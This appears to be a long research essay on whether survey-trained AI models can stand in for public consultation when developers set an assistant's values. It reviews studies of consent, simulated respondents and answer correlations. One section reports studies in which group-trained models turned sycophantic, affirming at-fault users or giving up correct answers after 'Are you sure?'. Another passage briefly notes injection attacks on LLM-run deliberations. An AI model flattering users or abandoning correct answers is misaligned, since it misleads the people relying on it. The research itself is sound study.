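Some of the things a public does are acts, such as giving consent or making a decision, and predicting that people would perform an act doesn't mean they have performed it. A surgeon who is certain that an awake patient would agree to an operation still has to ask. A court can't replace the jury with a model that has matched every past verdict, because the defendant is entitled to a decision by the jurors.

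A developer who predicts that 70% of the public would accept a policy for an assistant still lacks the permission that the public's consent would give. Pew's respondents agreed to answer polls, not to have their answers govern an AI system. Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) note in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* that people whose data trains AI systems often don't think of themselves as contributors and have little say over how developers design the systems.

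People who are consulted can give reasons for their views. They can complain that a question is badly framed or propose an option nobody listed, and their arguments can change other people's minds, as happened in the Texas polls on renewable energy. Participants can also say later that they were wrong. An opinion model only divides people among the answers the developer has written.

A model that stands in for the public can't be held to account. Elected representatives who ignore their voters may have to explain themselves and can lose their seats, but neither can happen to a model. People also can't withdraw from it. If a Pew respondent asked for their answers to be deleted, the model would still predict their opinions from the answers of people like them. It also makes predictions about many people who have never taken a survey.

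People may not find out that a stand-in has misrepresented them. In *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy* (Qi, Majumdar and Pournaras, 2026), two language models predicted the votes of respondents to surveys on three US presidential elections. The models got about 85% of individual votes right, but their totals for some demographic groups were wrong by 10 points or more. Asking the models repeatedly did not reduce these errors, and telling them to be fair could double the error for a group. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño-Rosero, 2026) studies attacks that insert text into a deliberation run by a language model to amplify some views or suppress others, and if models had replaced the participants, nobody would be present to object.

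*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan et al., 2024) argues that an AI system should follow norms that suit its social role and that the people affected have negotiated and agreed on. On this view, even a perfect record of preferences is the wrong target. An opinion model might try to predict the agreement instead, but what people accept in a negotiation depends on what others offer them. *Decentralising LLM Alignment* (Peter and Devlin, 2025) argues that present methods impose a narrow group's values on everyone and concentrate control in institutions that are already powerful. It calls for more pluralism and participation. An opinion model could make an assistant more pluralistic while leaving the developer in sole control of the questions, the reference population and the use of the answers.

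How much this objection matters depends on what makes a decision legitimate. If legitimacy requires actual consent, no prediction can supply it. If it requires principles that people could reasonably accept, as Gabriel's approach suggests, the developer doesn't have to ask anyone but would need better evidence than predicted poll answers. If it requires only that people get what they want, an accurate opinion model could be enough.

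Predictions of opinion can also serve democracy. *The Democratic Ethics of Artificially Intelligent Polling* (Cerina and Rouméas, *AI & Society*, 2025) defends AI election polls against objections about privacy, independent judgment, tactical voting and manipulation. But it defends polls that inform people who will then vote, and that defence does not extend to a model whose predictions decide the outcome.

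### What defenders can reply

Defenders of stand-ins can point out that developers don't consult the public now. The paid raters whose preferences shape assistants have no mandate from anyone, and few users know who they are. Replacing them with an opinion model would not deprive the public of any say it has now. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks present practice is acceptable, but it doesn't give the model a mandate. A cheap stand-in might also make real consultation less likely, because a developer could claim that the public was already represented.

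Defenders can add that every survey relies on some people to stand in for others. If a developer consults 1,000 Americans, more than 250 million other adults have not consented, and their views are also being predicted from the sample. The critic has to explain why inferring those views from 1,000 people is acceptable when inferring them from a model is not. One answer is that the 1,000 people are members of the public who can argue, object and raise matters the organisers had not thought of. But this is a stronger reason to value consultation as a way to get better decisions than as a form of consent.

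People can also authorise a stand-in. Gudiño and colleagues imagine giving every citizen a personal agent, trained on their own choices and under their control. Someone who set up such an agent, saw how it voted and could overrule it would have consented to it. Bachmann and colleagues likewise accept that advocacy groups or regulators may represent the public in technical decisions. But when an opinion model predicts how Hindus or people without a degree would answer, those people have not authorised it to stand in for them.

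It is unclear whether the public would authorise a stand-in if asked. Gudiño and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which more than 60% of people approved of a decision process that gave AI a quarter of the weight and politicians the rest. They also report that an "AI mayor" candidate in Tama City, near Tokyo, won 4,013 votes in 2018 but only 516 in 2022. Neither case involved a model of public opinion. To find out, a developer would have to consult the public on whether such a model could stand in for them.

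### Asking the public directly

Two AI companies have consulted the public about how their assistants should behave. One of them, Anthropic, worked with the Collective Intelligence Project in 2023 to ask about 1,000 American adults, chosen to be broadly representative, to help write a constitution for a chatbot. The constitution is a list of principles that a model uses during training to criticise and compare its own replies. Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024) describe the exercise in *Collective Constitutional AI*.

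Participants used Polis, an online platform where people vote on one another's statements and add their own. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. Anthropic's researchers removed duplicates, kept the statements with enough support across opinion groups, and reworded them as principles. About half of the ideas in the resulting constitution overlapped with Anthropic's own constitution. The public's version put more emphasis on objectivity and impartiality and on making the assistant accessible to people with disabilities.

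The researchers then trained one experimental model on each constitution. The two performed equally well on tests of language and mathematics, and people found them equally helpful and harmless. The model trained on the public's principles showed less bias on a test covering nine social characteristics, but on OpinionQA the two models reflected similar political views. Anthropic later drew on this research to add a principle on respect for disability rights to the constitution for Claude 3, released in 2024.

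In 2025, OpenAI asked more than 1,000 people from several countries to rank alternative replies to prompts on contested subjects. It compared their rankings with those implied by its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave, and found that they mostly agreed. It used the disagreements to propose changes to the document, adopting some, putting off others and rejecting the rest. OpenAI did not publish a before-and-after comparison of models like the one Anthropic published.

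Participants advised in both exercises, and the company made the final decisions. By the critic's standard, neither exercise obtained the public's consent or gave participants a way to make the company keep its commitments. But both let people disagree with the developer directly. The Anthropic participants could also propose their own principles, which an opinion model can't do when it only answers the questions a developer gives it.

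Consultations, like surveys, cover only a few of the questions that users ask. Even within the Anthropic exercise, participants cast only about 3% of the possible votes. Each statement received 34 votes on average, which would give a margin of error of about 17 points either way on an evenly split statement.

An opinion model could help fill these gaps. In the Brazilian study, predictions improved a sample most when the model had some of a person's choices and predicted the rest, rather than predicting new people's choices from their traits. A developer could do the same after a consultation, using each participant's votes to estimate how they would have voted on the statements they had not voted on. The organisers could then show participants the predicted votes and let them correct any that were wrong, which would not be possible for a group whose members had never taken part.

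## Whether the model reproduces a population or only its answers one question at a time

An opinion model can fill gaps in a consultation, or replace one, only if it behaves like the public it represents. Supporters point to SubPOP, whose predictions came much closer to real survey results than persona prompting did. Sceptics answer that those scores treat each question separately, while each person in a population has views on all of them. Supporters should lose confidence if a model got the percentages right on each question but combined answers in ways that real people don't. If a survey-trained model could predict how people's answers to questions it had never seen are related, nearly as well as a second sample of people would, sceptics should have fewer doubts.

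### What accurate percentages leave open

Suppose half of a population supports policy A and half supports policy B. Very different publics fit that description:

| | Supporters of A all support B | Views on A and B are unrelated | Supporters of A all oppose B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support A | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Support B | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Support both | 50% | 25% | 0% |
| Support neither | 50% | 25% | 0% |

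A model that learns one question at a time sees only the top two rows, which are the same in every column. If a share *a* supports A and a share *b* supports B, the share *s* who support both can lie anywhere in the range

$$\max(0,\; a+b-1) \;\le\; s \;\le\; \min(a, b)$$

*Simulating Respondents, Not Single Questions* (Huang, Li and Shao, 2026) illustrates the problem with two publics like those in the outer columns. Each answer has the same percentage in both publics, but no combination of answers occurs in both.

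The range of possible combined results widens as questions are added. Suppose a developer drafts ten principles for an assistant, and an opinion model correctly predicts that 80% of the public would accept each one. The share who accept all ten could be anywhere from zero to 80%, and would be about 11% if people's views on the ten were unrelated. The percentages also don't show how the rejections are spread across people. The same fifth of the public might reject all ten principles, or everyone might reject exactly two. A welfare function that protects the least satisfied juror would treat those two publics very differently.

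### Correlations across ten groups

Williams, Weeber and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Marginal Distributions*, tested two models on both single questions and the links between them, using 193 questions from the World Values Survey and ten groups, including Germans, women and conservatives. One was OpinionGPT, a set of adapters (small add-ons to a language model's weights), each trained on posts from a Reddit forum where one group answers questions. The other was Phi-3-mini, the small model underneath the adapters, prompted to answer as a member of each group. Each version answered every question 500 times.

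On single questions, the adapters came closer to the survey than the unprompted model did for all ten groups, and they improved on that model more than persona prompting did for eight. The adapters also made the model's answers more varied, often more varied than the group's own, while persona prompting made the model's answers less varied.

To measure the links between questions, Williams and colleagues averaged each group's answers to each question. Two questions correlate if the groups that score high on one also score high on the other. The researchers excluded 18 questions without ordered answers, leaving 175 questions and 15,225 pairs. They then compared the models' correlations with the human ones.

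| | Match with the human pattern (1 is perfect) | Typical error in a correlation (0 is perfect) |
|---|---|---|
| Adapters trained on Reddit | 0.09 | 0.64 |
| Persona prompting | 0.16 | 0.68 |
| Human averages shuffled among the groups | 0.00 | 0.85 |
| One half of the human sample against the other | 1.00 | 0.01 |

Persona prompting was slightly better at identifying which questions have correlated answers, though the adapters were slightly closer on the size of those correlations. When the researchers grouped the questions into 12 topics, the adapters' match with the human pattern fell to about zero and persona prompting's rose to 0.24. Both methods were far from the human result.

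This is good evidence that accuracy on single questions doesn't guarantee accuracy on the links between them. But the adapters were trained on Reddit data, so it isn't evidence about survey-trained models.

The correlations also describe ten overlapping groups, not individual people. *Shared Autoregressive Context Can Distort Relationships in Synthetic Data* (2026) points out that a relationship that holds across countries need not hold among the people in each country. If 80% of one group and 20% of another support each of two policies, the group averages are perfectly correlated, but within each group, people's views of the two policies might be unrelated. Williams and colleagues suggest having a model complete whole questionnaires, with each answer depending on the earlier ones, so that researchers can compute correlations from simulated individuals.

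### Training on whole questionnaires

Huang and colleagues ran a test of that kind on models trained on survey answers. They used 21 questions about personal values from the European Social Survey and 12 questions about confidence in the classroom from an international survey of teachers. In one method, which follows SubPOP's approach, a model trains on single questions and then draws each simulated person's answers separately. Their own method, FullRespondent-LLM, works in three steps:

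1. One model trains on single answers and estimates the share of a population that chooses each option.
2. Another model trains on complete questionnaires, predicting each answer from the person's background and previous answers. It then fills in 16 candidate questionnaires for each simulated respondent.
3. The method gives each candidate questionnaire a weight, chosen so that the weighted percentages match the shares from step 1, and draws the final respondents according to those weights.

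To illustrate the weighting, suppose the candidates show 50% support for A and 40% for B, while the model from step 1 estimates 60% and 50%.

| Answers to A and B | Share of candidates | Weight | Share after weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes, yes | 30% | 1.33 | 40% |
| Yes, no | 20% | 1.00 | 20% |
| No, yes | 10% | 1.00 | 10% |
| No, no | 40% | 0.75 | 30% |

Both percentages now match their targets, and the link between the answers is as strong as before. Among the candidates, the odds of supporting B are 1.5 for people who support A and 0.25 for people who don't, a ratio of 6. After weighting, the odds are 2 for people who support A and 1/3 for people who don't, so the ratio is still 6.

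Huang and colleagues measured consistency with Cronbach's alpha, a standard statistic for a set of *r* related questions:

$$\alpha = \frac{r}{r-1}\left(1 - \frac{\sum_j \mathrm{Var}(Y_j)}{\mathrm{Var}\big(\sum_j Y_j\big)}\right)$$

$Y_j$ is a person's answer to question *j*. If the answers are unrelated, the variance of people's total scores equals the sum of the variances for each question, and alpha is zero. Alpha approaches 1 as people who score high on one question increasingly score high on all the others. The table gives results for Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, on values questions absent from its training. The first two rows are Jensen–Shannon divergences.

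| Average error (lower is better) | Prompt only | Trained on single questions | FullRespondent-LLM | Two human samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers to one question | 0.075 | 0.024 | 0.024 | 0.007 |
| Combinations of answers to related questions | 0.124 | 0.037 | 0.021 | below 0.001 |
| Cronbach's alpha | 0.507 | 0.363 | 0.078 | 0.007 |

Training on single questions removed about two thirds of the error on single questions but only just over a quarter of the error in alpha. The results were even worse on the teachers' survey, where alpha was off by 0.64 to 0.83. Since alpha rarely exceeds 0.9 even for a good scale, the simulated teachers' answers must have been almost unrelated to one another.

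The sceptics are therefore right about models trained one question at a time, but supporters can reply that the fault lies in the training data, which developers can correct. On measures that depend on several answers at once, FullRespondent-LLM closed 81 to 86% of the gap between an untrained model and a repeat human sample on the values questions. This is the strongest result so far in favour of using survey-trained models as simulated populations.

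The error on combinations of answers was still more than twenty times the error between two human samples. Huang and colleagues tested two small models with one training run each, and they scored combinations only among questions written to measure the same trait, whose answers should go together. A stand-in for the public would also have to reproduce how views on abortion relate to views on taxes.

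The method needs each respondent's full set of answers, which SubPOP's dataset doesn't include. Learning the links between answers doesn't seem to require much data. With 1,000 training respondents, about the size of an ordinary poll, the error in alpha was 0.066, no worse than with 28,000. But the error on single questions more than doubled, to 0.054.

*Can Model Answer Probabilities Represent Survey Populations?* (2026) warns that a model's predictions of each answer from the others may not describe any single population, because the order in which it answers can change the combinations it produces. Huang and colleagues shuffle the questions during training and use a new order for each candidate, which averages over the differences between orders but does not remove their cause.

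A person's answers to part of a survey may also predict the rest better than other data about them. Lee, Perelli and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Driven Personas for Survey Simulation*, had a model write descriptions of people from their film reviews, shopping histories or answers to other surveys. Prompts with these descriptions rarely did better than a prompt that named one trait, such as "male". Descriptions written from answers to the same survey predicted its remaining questions better as the number of answers grew, with the largest gains for small groups. The study scored each question separately, so it doesn't show whether each simulated person's answers were coherent as a set.

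### Simulated publics that are too coherent

Persona prompting can also fail in the opposite way, by making opinions too strongly correlated. In *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation*, Bang, Kim and Min (2026) gave three models the age, gender, race, education, party and ideology of real American respondents. The simulated people's opinions on unrelated issues, such as climate policy and veterans' health care, were 1.6 to 4.6 times as strongly correlated as real people's, and party explained 2.5 to 7.6 times as much of the variation in their answers. GPT-6.1-Sol, the most advanced model, had the largest errors, although it answered all of a persona's questions at once, which may have made its answers more consistent.

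The difference from Huang and colleagues' result probably comes from what the profile contains. A model given someone's party can guess most of their opinions from it, and does so too readily. If the profile contains little about a person's politics, the model has little to connect its guesses on different questions. A developer who relied on the party-based personas would see two camps that keep closely to party lines, and might abandon a compromise that many real people would accept.

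Bang and colleagues also show that the usual remedies, raising the temperature or telling the model that real people hold mixed views, weaken the correlations by making each simulated person answer more randomly. One of the surveys asked most of its respondents the same questions again ten days later, and their answers were fairly stable. With these remedies, the answers of one model's simulated people were only 33 to 59% as stable as the human answers.

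Bang and colleagues' alternative gives each simulated person lasting differences from their party: a level of interest in politics, a set of priorities among six values, and departures from the party line on particular issues. People with less interest depart more often, which follows Converse's finding that ideological consistency is mostly a trait of the politically engaged. The method needs only published percentages for the whole public and for each party. In their comparison of methods with similar stability, it had the lowest error on correlations in all six combinations of model and survey, though the error was still larger than that between two human samples.

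### Describing a public and playing its members

A stand-in can state a group's percentages or answer as individual members of the group, and post-trained models are much better at stating percentages. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, told GPT-4o to choose A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time. It chose A in all 200 separate requests. When they asked it to write out the distribution, it gave the correct percentages. When they asked for a random whole number from 1 to 100, it chose 42 in 78% of its replies.

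The same thing happened with survey questions. The researchers put 100 OpinionQA questions to 100 personas, and separately asked the model to state the public's percentages for each question. They measured error by total variation distance, the share of answers that would have to change for two distributions to match. The error was 0.46 for the personas and 0.22 for the stated percentages. In a test repeated 50 times, 57% of persona-question pairs produced the same answer every time. Choosing personas to match Pew's respondents didn't help. Varying the order of the options and the phrasing between personas reduced the personas' error to 0.36.

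Post-training makes the problem worse. Jang and colleagues tested OLMo-2, an open model whose developers released a version from each stage of training, on simple distributions like the 70/30 split. Its error rose at every stage of post-training, from 0.24 for the base model to 0.44 for the finished one. In a separate model family, further training on ordinary text and code did not cause a similar increase.

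*Emulate or Estimate?* compares three base models with their post-trained versions on 59 Pew questions about the economy. The table shows the range of total variation distances in each case.

| | Stating the percentages | Answering as individuals |
|---|---|---|
| Base models | 0.22–0.28 | 0.25–0.27 |
| Post-trained models | 0.19–0.29 | 0.37–0.46 |

Giving every answer an equal share would have scored 0.27, and even the base models barely beat that when answering as individuals. They did better on a measure that accounts for the order of the answers. Base models shrank the differences between groups to about 70% of their real size, while post-trained models roughly doubled them. Claude Opus 4.6, a much larger post-trained model, had the lowest error when stating percentages, at 0.14.

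These results suggest that the choice of model should depend on its use. A developer who needs target shares for training, or a list of questions on which an assistant looks biased, can use a model that predicts only the percentage of people who would give each answer. Simulating jurors requires a model of individual people, because each juror must score many replies from the same point of view. Otherwise, the welfare function will combine scores from jurors whose views change between replies.

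Survey training can repair part of the damage. Jang and colleagues suggest changing the training objective to reward a model for matching a distribution instead of giving one preferred answer, as SubPOP's objective does for survey answers. On OpinionQA, SubPOP's training brought a chat model almost level with the fine-tuned base model. But the model still outputs percentages for a group rather than individual people who could serve as jurors.

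### What pollsters found

Some of the most detailed tests come from Verasight, an American company that sells surveys of real people and therefore benefits if simulated ones fail. It has published its prompts, questions and error figures, which makes its results easier to check. *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?* (Morris, Leff and Enns, 2026) describes four experiments for the company, none of which used a model fine-tuned on surveys.

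In one study, GPT-4o-mini answered on behalf of 1,500 real respondents from a description of their traits. It was about four points off on approval of Donald Trump, but errors reached 30 points for some small groups, and it put the wrong side ahead on a new question about zoning rules. In another, GPT-5.2 answered 52 questions on topics from health care to technology and was off by an average of 14.5 points per answer option. Verasight's *Can Large Language Models Replicate Survey Data Across Topics?* reports that 43% of real respondents, but all of the simulated ones, said an undergraduate degree is "somewhat important" in today's job market.

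In the fourth experiment, Morris and colleagues tried to build the best simulated poll the company could. They drew 1,000 people from census records and used statistical models, fitted to about 15,000 Verasight interviews, to assign each one a party, ideology and past vote. GPT-5.4 then estimated how likely each person was to give each answer to 16 questions. The average error was 6.6 points. The error was only 1.8 points on voting intention for Congress and 2.1 on approval of Trump, about what a repeat poll would produce, but it reached 12.8 points on questions that pollsters ask less often. Raising the number of simulated people from 500 to 5,000 made almost no difference, since a larger sample can't correct a model's bias.

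Errors were larger within the parties, at 10.4 points for independents, 11.7 for Republicans and 13.8 for Democrats. The extreme case is Wu and Bodhwani's hypothetical model, which swaps two groups' opinions and still gets the total exactly right. The overall error is a weighted average of the groups' errors,

$$e = \sum_g w_g\, e_g$$

where $w_g$ is the group's share of the population and $e_g$ its error, counted as negative when the model guesses too low. If a model puts support 14 points too low among Democrats and 12 points too high among an equal number of Republicans, it is only one point off overall. Verasight's model erred in this way, pulling each party's answers towards an even split.

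This is the opposite of Bang and colleagues' finding that party matters too much to simulated people, possibly because Morris and colleagues predicted each person's party, ideology and past vote with separate statistical models. Some simulated Democrats may therefore have had conservative views or a past Republican vote, which few real Democrats have, and the language model would have placed them nearer the middle. If so, the traits had the same problem as answers that a model predicts one question at a time.

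Morris and colleagues say that fine-tuning on surveys might help, but that questions about new events would require new surveys anyway. *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026) reports a preregistered test of fine-tuning with 22 questions. Fine-tuning made the simulated answers about as varied as the real ones, but the two distributions still differed statistically significantly on all 22 questions for one fine-tuned model and on 21 for another. Significance tests can detect small differences when samples are large, so these counts don't show how far apart the answers were.

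Digital twins of individual people have produced better figures. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *A Mega-Study of Digital Twins Reveals Strengths, Weaknesses and Opportunities*, cite a study that built twins of more than 1,000 people from interviews. The twins matched those people's answers on the General Social Survey 85% as accurately as the people matched their own answers when they were asked again. A similar project, using people's answers to about 500 questions, reached 88%.

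Those tests used existing surveys and experiments, which the models may have seen in training. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* reports 19 studies, including some new ones, that Peng and colleagues ran with the twins from the 500-question project. The twins' answers were 75% accurate, but random answers scored 63%, and personas with only demographic traits did about as well as the twins. Detailed information made the twins better at distinguishing between people, although the correlation between a twin's answers and its human's was still only about 0.2. The researchers calculate that the twins were about as informative as ten human respondents for estimating the public's average answer. The twins were least accurate on politics, and more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate views.

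### A test that would settle the matter

No published study appears to have tested a survey-trained model on everything a simulated population would have to get right. Such a test would combine parts of the studies above. Researchers would train a model on complete questionnaires, stop training, and register its predictions for a new survey before anyone answered it. The survey would cover several unrelated issues and include questions pollsters hadn't asked before. Researchers would question some respondents again ten days later.

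The researchers would then score the model on four things:

- the percentages within each group, including small groups and combinations of traits
- how often the same person gives each pair of answers, especially on unrelated issues
- how much of the variation in answers party explains
- how often a simulated person gives the same answer twice, compared with a real one

For each score, the difference between two random halves of the human sample would show the best result to expect. The model should also have to beat a simpler method. In *Plausible but Not Valid*, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026) use a Gaussian copula, a statistical technique that reproduces the percentages and correlations in a sample of human answers without a language model. They argue that a language model that can't beat the copula on those measures adds nothing to the human data. According to Bang and colleagues,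 the copula did as well as the best language models in that study.

A copula needs some human answers to the new questions, so the fair comparison is with one fitted to a small pilot survey. If the model did as well as a copula fitted to 2,000 people, including on unrelated issues and small groups, sceptics would have little reason left to dispute its accuracy. If it got the percentages for each question right but not the combinations of answers, a developer could still use it to suggest target shares or find questions worth testing, but not as a jury. If a copula fitted to 100 people did better than the model, the developer could interview 100 people instead.

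## Whether survey answers carry over to ordinary conversations

A model could pass all of those tests and still be a poor guide for an assistant, because the tests only measure how well it predicts survey answers. In a survey, people choose among options that a pollster has written. People ask an assistant for help, advice or an explanation, and an opinion is only one of the things they might judge in its reply.

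The case for using a survey-trained model as a stand-in relies on the assumptions that training an assistant on survey answers changes its ordinary replies as the developer intended, and that people prefer replies that agree with their survey answers. Researchers have tested the first assumption, with mixed results, but have hardly tested the second.

### How often contested questions come up

Zu (2026), in *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence*, used a language model to classify users' messages in 4.30 million public conversations from 2023 to 2025. Politics came up in 3.9% of them, and users seldom stated an opinion when it did.

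| Source of the conversations | Conversations | Political | Political ones in which the user states an opinion | All conversations with a stated political opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat (free public access to ChatGPT) | 3,176,122 | 3.3% | 8.2% | 0.3% |
| LMSYS-Chat (a site for comparing models) | 991,075 | 3.9% | 10.6% | 0.4% |
| ShareChat (conversations that users made public) | 129,337 | 18.7% | 27.8% | 5.2% |

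In 64.7% of political messages, users wanted information or an explanation. They wanted help with writing in 13.0% and with processing a document in 11.8%, and they expressed or argued for an opinion in 9.4%. Zu's definition of politics is broad enough to include questions about benefits and official forms, and human coders disagreed with the model on about a quarter of the messages it labelled political. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) used a stricter definition and still classed a similar share as political, 3.5% of 42,300 American conversations from WildChat.

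None of these collections is a random sample of AI users, and how often politics or opinions come up varies with circumstances. In WildChat, politics came up in 2.6% of conversations with a single user message and 12.4% of those with eleven or more. American users became more likely to state opinions after the Associated Press called the 2024 presidential election.

A subject that comes up in a small share of messages can still involve many people. ChatGPT users sent about 18 billion messages a week in July 2025, so a subject that came up in 1% of them would have come up 180 million times a week.

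Values can also matter when nobody mentions politics. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, give the example of a user who writes, "I'm struggling with a loss." Some people would want a reply that draws on their faith, and others a secular one. Zu's count would miss this conversation, so 3.9% is a poor estimate of how often values matter, though it is better evidence that few users ask for anything like a survey answer.

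### Training models on a group's answers

Zhao, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy*, come closest to testing the first assumption. They trained models to adopt the opinions of particular groups, then checked whether this also made the models more likely to agree with users at the expense of accuracy (sycophancy).

The researchers used four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters and 13 American groups, defined by party, gender, education, income or marital status. To create the training data, a language model rewrote OpinionQA's Pew questions as chat messages, with replies arguing for each option. The preferred reply always argued for the group's most common answer. They held back 265 questions for testing.

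They compared a one-line prompt naming the user's group, with no training, to supervised fine-tuning on the preferred replies and DPO on pairs of preferred and rejected replies. This produced 156 versions of the models.

The researchers scored each version by checking whether the prewritten reply it gave the highest probability argued for the group's most common answer. They then ran seven tests of sycophancy. Three used 200 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. The researchers chose posts whose writers the forum had judged to be at fault, and another model rated each reply from 1 to 5 on three traits. The other four used factual questions. In some, the user hinted at a right or wrong answer, and in others the user responded to the model's answer with "Are you sure?"

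The test questions did not mention any group, and neither did the prompts given to the trained versions. The researchers also removed posts that revealed the author's group, although human checkers could still infer the author's gender or marital status in 18% of a sample of the remaining posts.

The table gives scores averaged over all groups and models. The published sycophancy tables leave out the untrained models, but every method started from the same four models, so differences between columns show how differently the methods changed them.

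| | Prompt naming the group | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the group's most common answer (40% before training) | 41% | 45% | 47% |
| Affirmed the author (1–5) | 2.79 | 2.52 | 2.80 |
| Hedged its assessment (1–5) | 3.29 | 1.93 | 3.33 |
| Accepted the author's account (1–5) | 4.45 | 4.64 | 4.41 |
| Accuracy lost when the user's hint was misleading | 4.1 points | 7.6 points | 5.1 points |
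| Accuracy gained over all hints, right and wrong | 3.6 points | 2.3 points | 3.3 points |
| Gave up a correct answer after "Are you sure?" | 13.0% | 13.7% | 12.2% |
| Accuracy gained after "Are you sure?" | 5.1 points | 9.1 points | 6.2 points |

DPO matched the groups' opinions best and changed the models' manner least. Supervised fine-tuning made all 52 of its versions blunter, by more than a point on the five-point scale. It also made 81% of them less affirming and nearly all of them more likely to accept the author's account. These changes probably occurred because the training data contained only replies that argued for one view without hedging.

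A model could improve its match to a group by learning answers that are popular with everyone. Zhao and colleagues tested for this using questions where two groups' most common answers differ. The DPO models chose their own group's answer 40.6% of the time and the other group's 28.0%, compared with 29.1% for each before training, so they had learned something specific to each group. In the remaining 31% of cases, they chose neither group's most common answer.

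The gains were also modest. After DPO, the models still missed the group's most common answer on more than half of the test questions. Zhang, McKeown and Muresan's model, which answered in survey form with the group named, chose the most common answer 72% of the time. Some of the gap may come from the change of format, though the two studies also differ in other ways.

The next table shows DPO results by group, averaged over the four models. Ratings of the replies to Reddit posts can be compared only within a category, because each category had its own set of posts.

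| Group | Match before | Match after | Affirmed the author (1–5) | Gave up a correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 40% | 53% | 2.93 | 10% |
| Republicans | 35% | 42% | 2.66 | 13% |
| Men | 41% | 44% | 2.76 | 12% |
| Women | 39% | 48% | 2.82 | 13% |
| High school or less | 39% | 45% | 2.72 | 13% |
| Some college | 41% | 48% | 2.82 | 13% |
| College degree | 40% | 48% | 2.84 | 11% |
| Low income | 40% | 49% | 2.77 | 13% |
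| Middle income | 41% | 47% | 2.78 | 12% |
| High income | 40% | 46% | 2.83 | 12% |
| Married or partnered | 40% | 45% | 2.78 | 12% |
| Previously married | 40% | 46% | 2.78 | 14% |
| Never married | 40% | 49% | 2.91 | 11% |

The match improved for every group. Democrats started with a better match than Republicans and gained about twice as much from the same amount of training. Women gained about three times as much as men. The differences in gain between education groups and between income groups were small enough to be due to chance.

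The changes in sycophancy also depended on whose answers the models were trained on. Compared with the untrained models, training on Democrats' answers made replies to the Reddit posts more affirming, and training on Republicans' answers made them less affirming by about the same amount. The increase appeared in three of the four models and the decrease in all four. Models trained on Democrats' answers also gave up fewer correct answers when challenged than they had before training, while those trained on Republicans' answers did not improve. Among the other measures, only the change in accuracy after a challenge differed between groups by more than chance would produce.

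In one post, the writer had left work for five hours while their grandmother was in hospital, and a supervisor later accused them of taking advantage. A model trained on Democrats' answers replied that the employer might have a staffing problem, while one trained on Republicans' answers pointed to workplace policies on time off. The most similar question in the training data was whether the respondent had cut their working hours to balance work and family. Democrats most often answered yes, and Republicans most often answered no.

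Zhao and colleagues warn that this similarity doesn't prove that the question caused the replies. If it did, there would be another problem, because the question was about what respondents had done, not what they thought employers should allow, and the training data turned their answers into a position for the model to defend.

These results partly support the first assumption. Training on survey answers changes how a model handles personal disputes that the surveys didn't cover, and the change depends on whose answers it learned. However, nobody asked Democrats and Republicans to judge the same posts, so the models may have extended each group's opinions in ways its members would reject.

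The study also can't show what happens when an assistant gives each answer as often as people in the population do, because its models learned only each group's most common answer. The researchers trained each version only once, so some differences between groups may come from chance variation between training runs.

### Lowering one value at a time

*From Value Conditioning to Behavioral Shift* more cleanly tests whether questionnaire training affects other behaviour. It uses 594 researcher-written descriptions covering ten basic values, such as security, achievement and conformity. The researchers had each of three models rate how much every description motivated it, from 1 to 6. They then trained a separate version of each model for each value, with that value's descriptions rated 1 and the other ratings unchanged.

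On new descriptions, ratings of the chosen value fell by 2.3 to 2.6 points on average, while ratings of the other values changed by 0.2 to 0.6. The researchers then had the models judge disputes from the same kind of Reddit forum. In one example, a person who just got out of debt refuses to lend a friend a large sum. A model that gives less weight to security should be more likely to blame that person. The researchers measured how much probability moved towards the expected verdict, counting movement to a neutral verdict as half.

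| Value lowered | Falcon3 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security | +10.6 | +12.4 | +60.7 |
| Achievement | +13.7 | +19.2 | +39.6 |
| Self-direction | +12.5 | +25.6 | +8.7 |
| Universalism | +3.6 | +8.2 | +14.6 |
| Benevolence | +3.5 | +9.0 | +14.0 |
| Power | −0.9 | +7.4 | +5.4 |
| Conformity | −3.6 | −2.4 | −3.0 |
| Weighted average | +5.1 | +10.6 | +18.5 |

Training on conformity did not carry over in any of the three models, although their ratings of it had fallen. Most of the descriptions of conformity were about following rules or showing restraint. When the researchers rewrote them to describe actions, the change in verdicts became positive in every model, at 2.0 to 3.6. Rewriting descriptions in the opposite direction weakened the effect for three values that had carried over. Wording therefore affects how far training on survey answers spreads, as well as the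 answers themselves.

The researchers also tested the models in a text adventure game that rewards players for points and achievements. Lowering achievement reduced all three models' scores and their harmful acts. Lowering power had mixed effects.

The training reduced general ability only slightly. Average scores fell by 1.3 to 2.3 percentage points on a broad knowledge test and by 0.2 to 2.0 points on school mathematics problems.

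These effects are weak evidence of how much matching a model's values to a real public's would change its choices. Pushing a value to the bottom of the scale is far more drastic than moving it to a population's average, and raising values to 6 had much weaker effects. The models also only chose a verdict or a numbered action, so the study didn't test the advice they would write in a conversation.

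### Asking people to judge replies

A developer could avoid the carry-over problem by asking a representative sample to judge an assistant's replies directly. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) was an early attempt at this. Its 1,500 English-speaking participants, crowdworkers in many countries, first completed a survey about their background and how they wanted language models to behave. They then rated models' replies, and the dataset links each rating to the participant's profile. It includes samples that match the British and American censuses.

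PRISM has 27,172 comparisons between replies, but only one person rated the replies to each prompt, so it can't show how a population would divide over a particular comparison.

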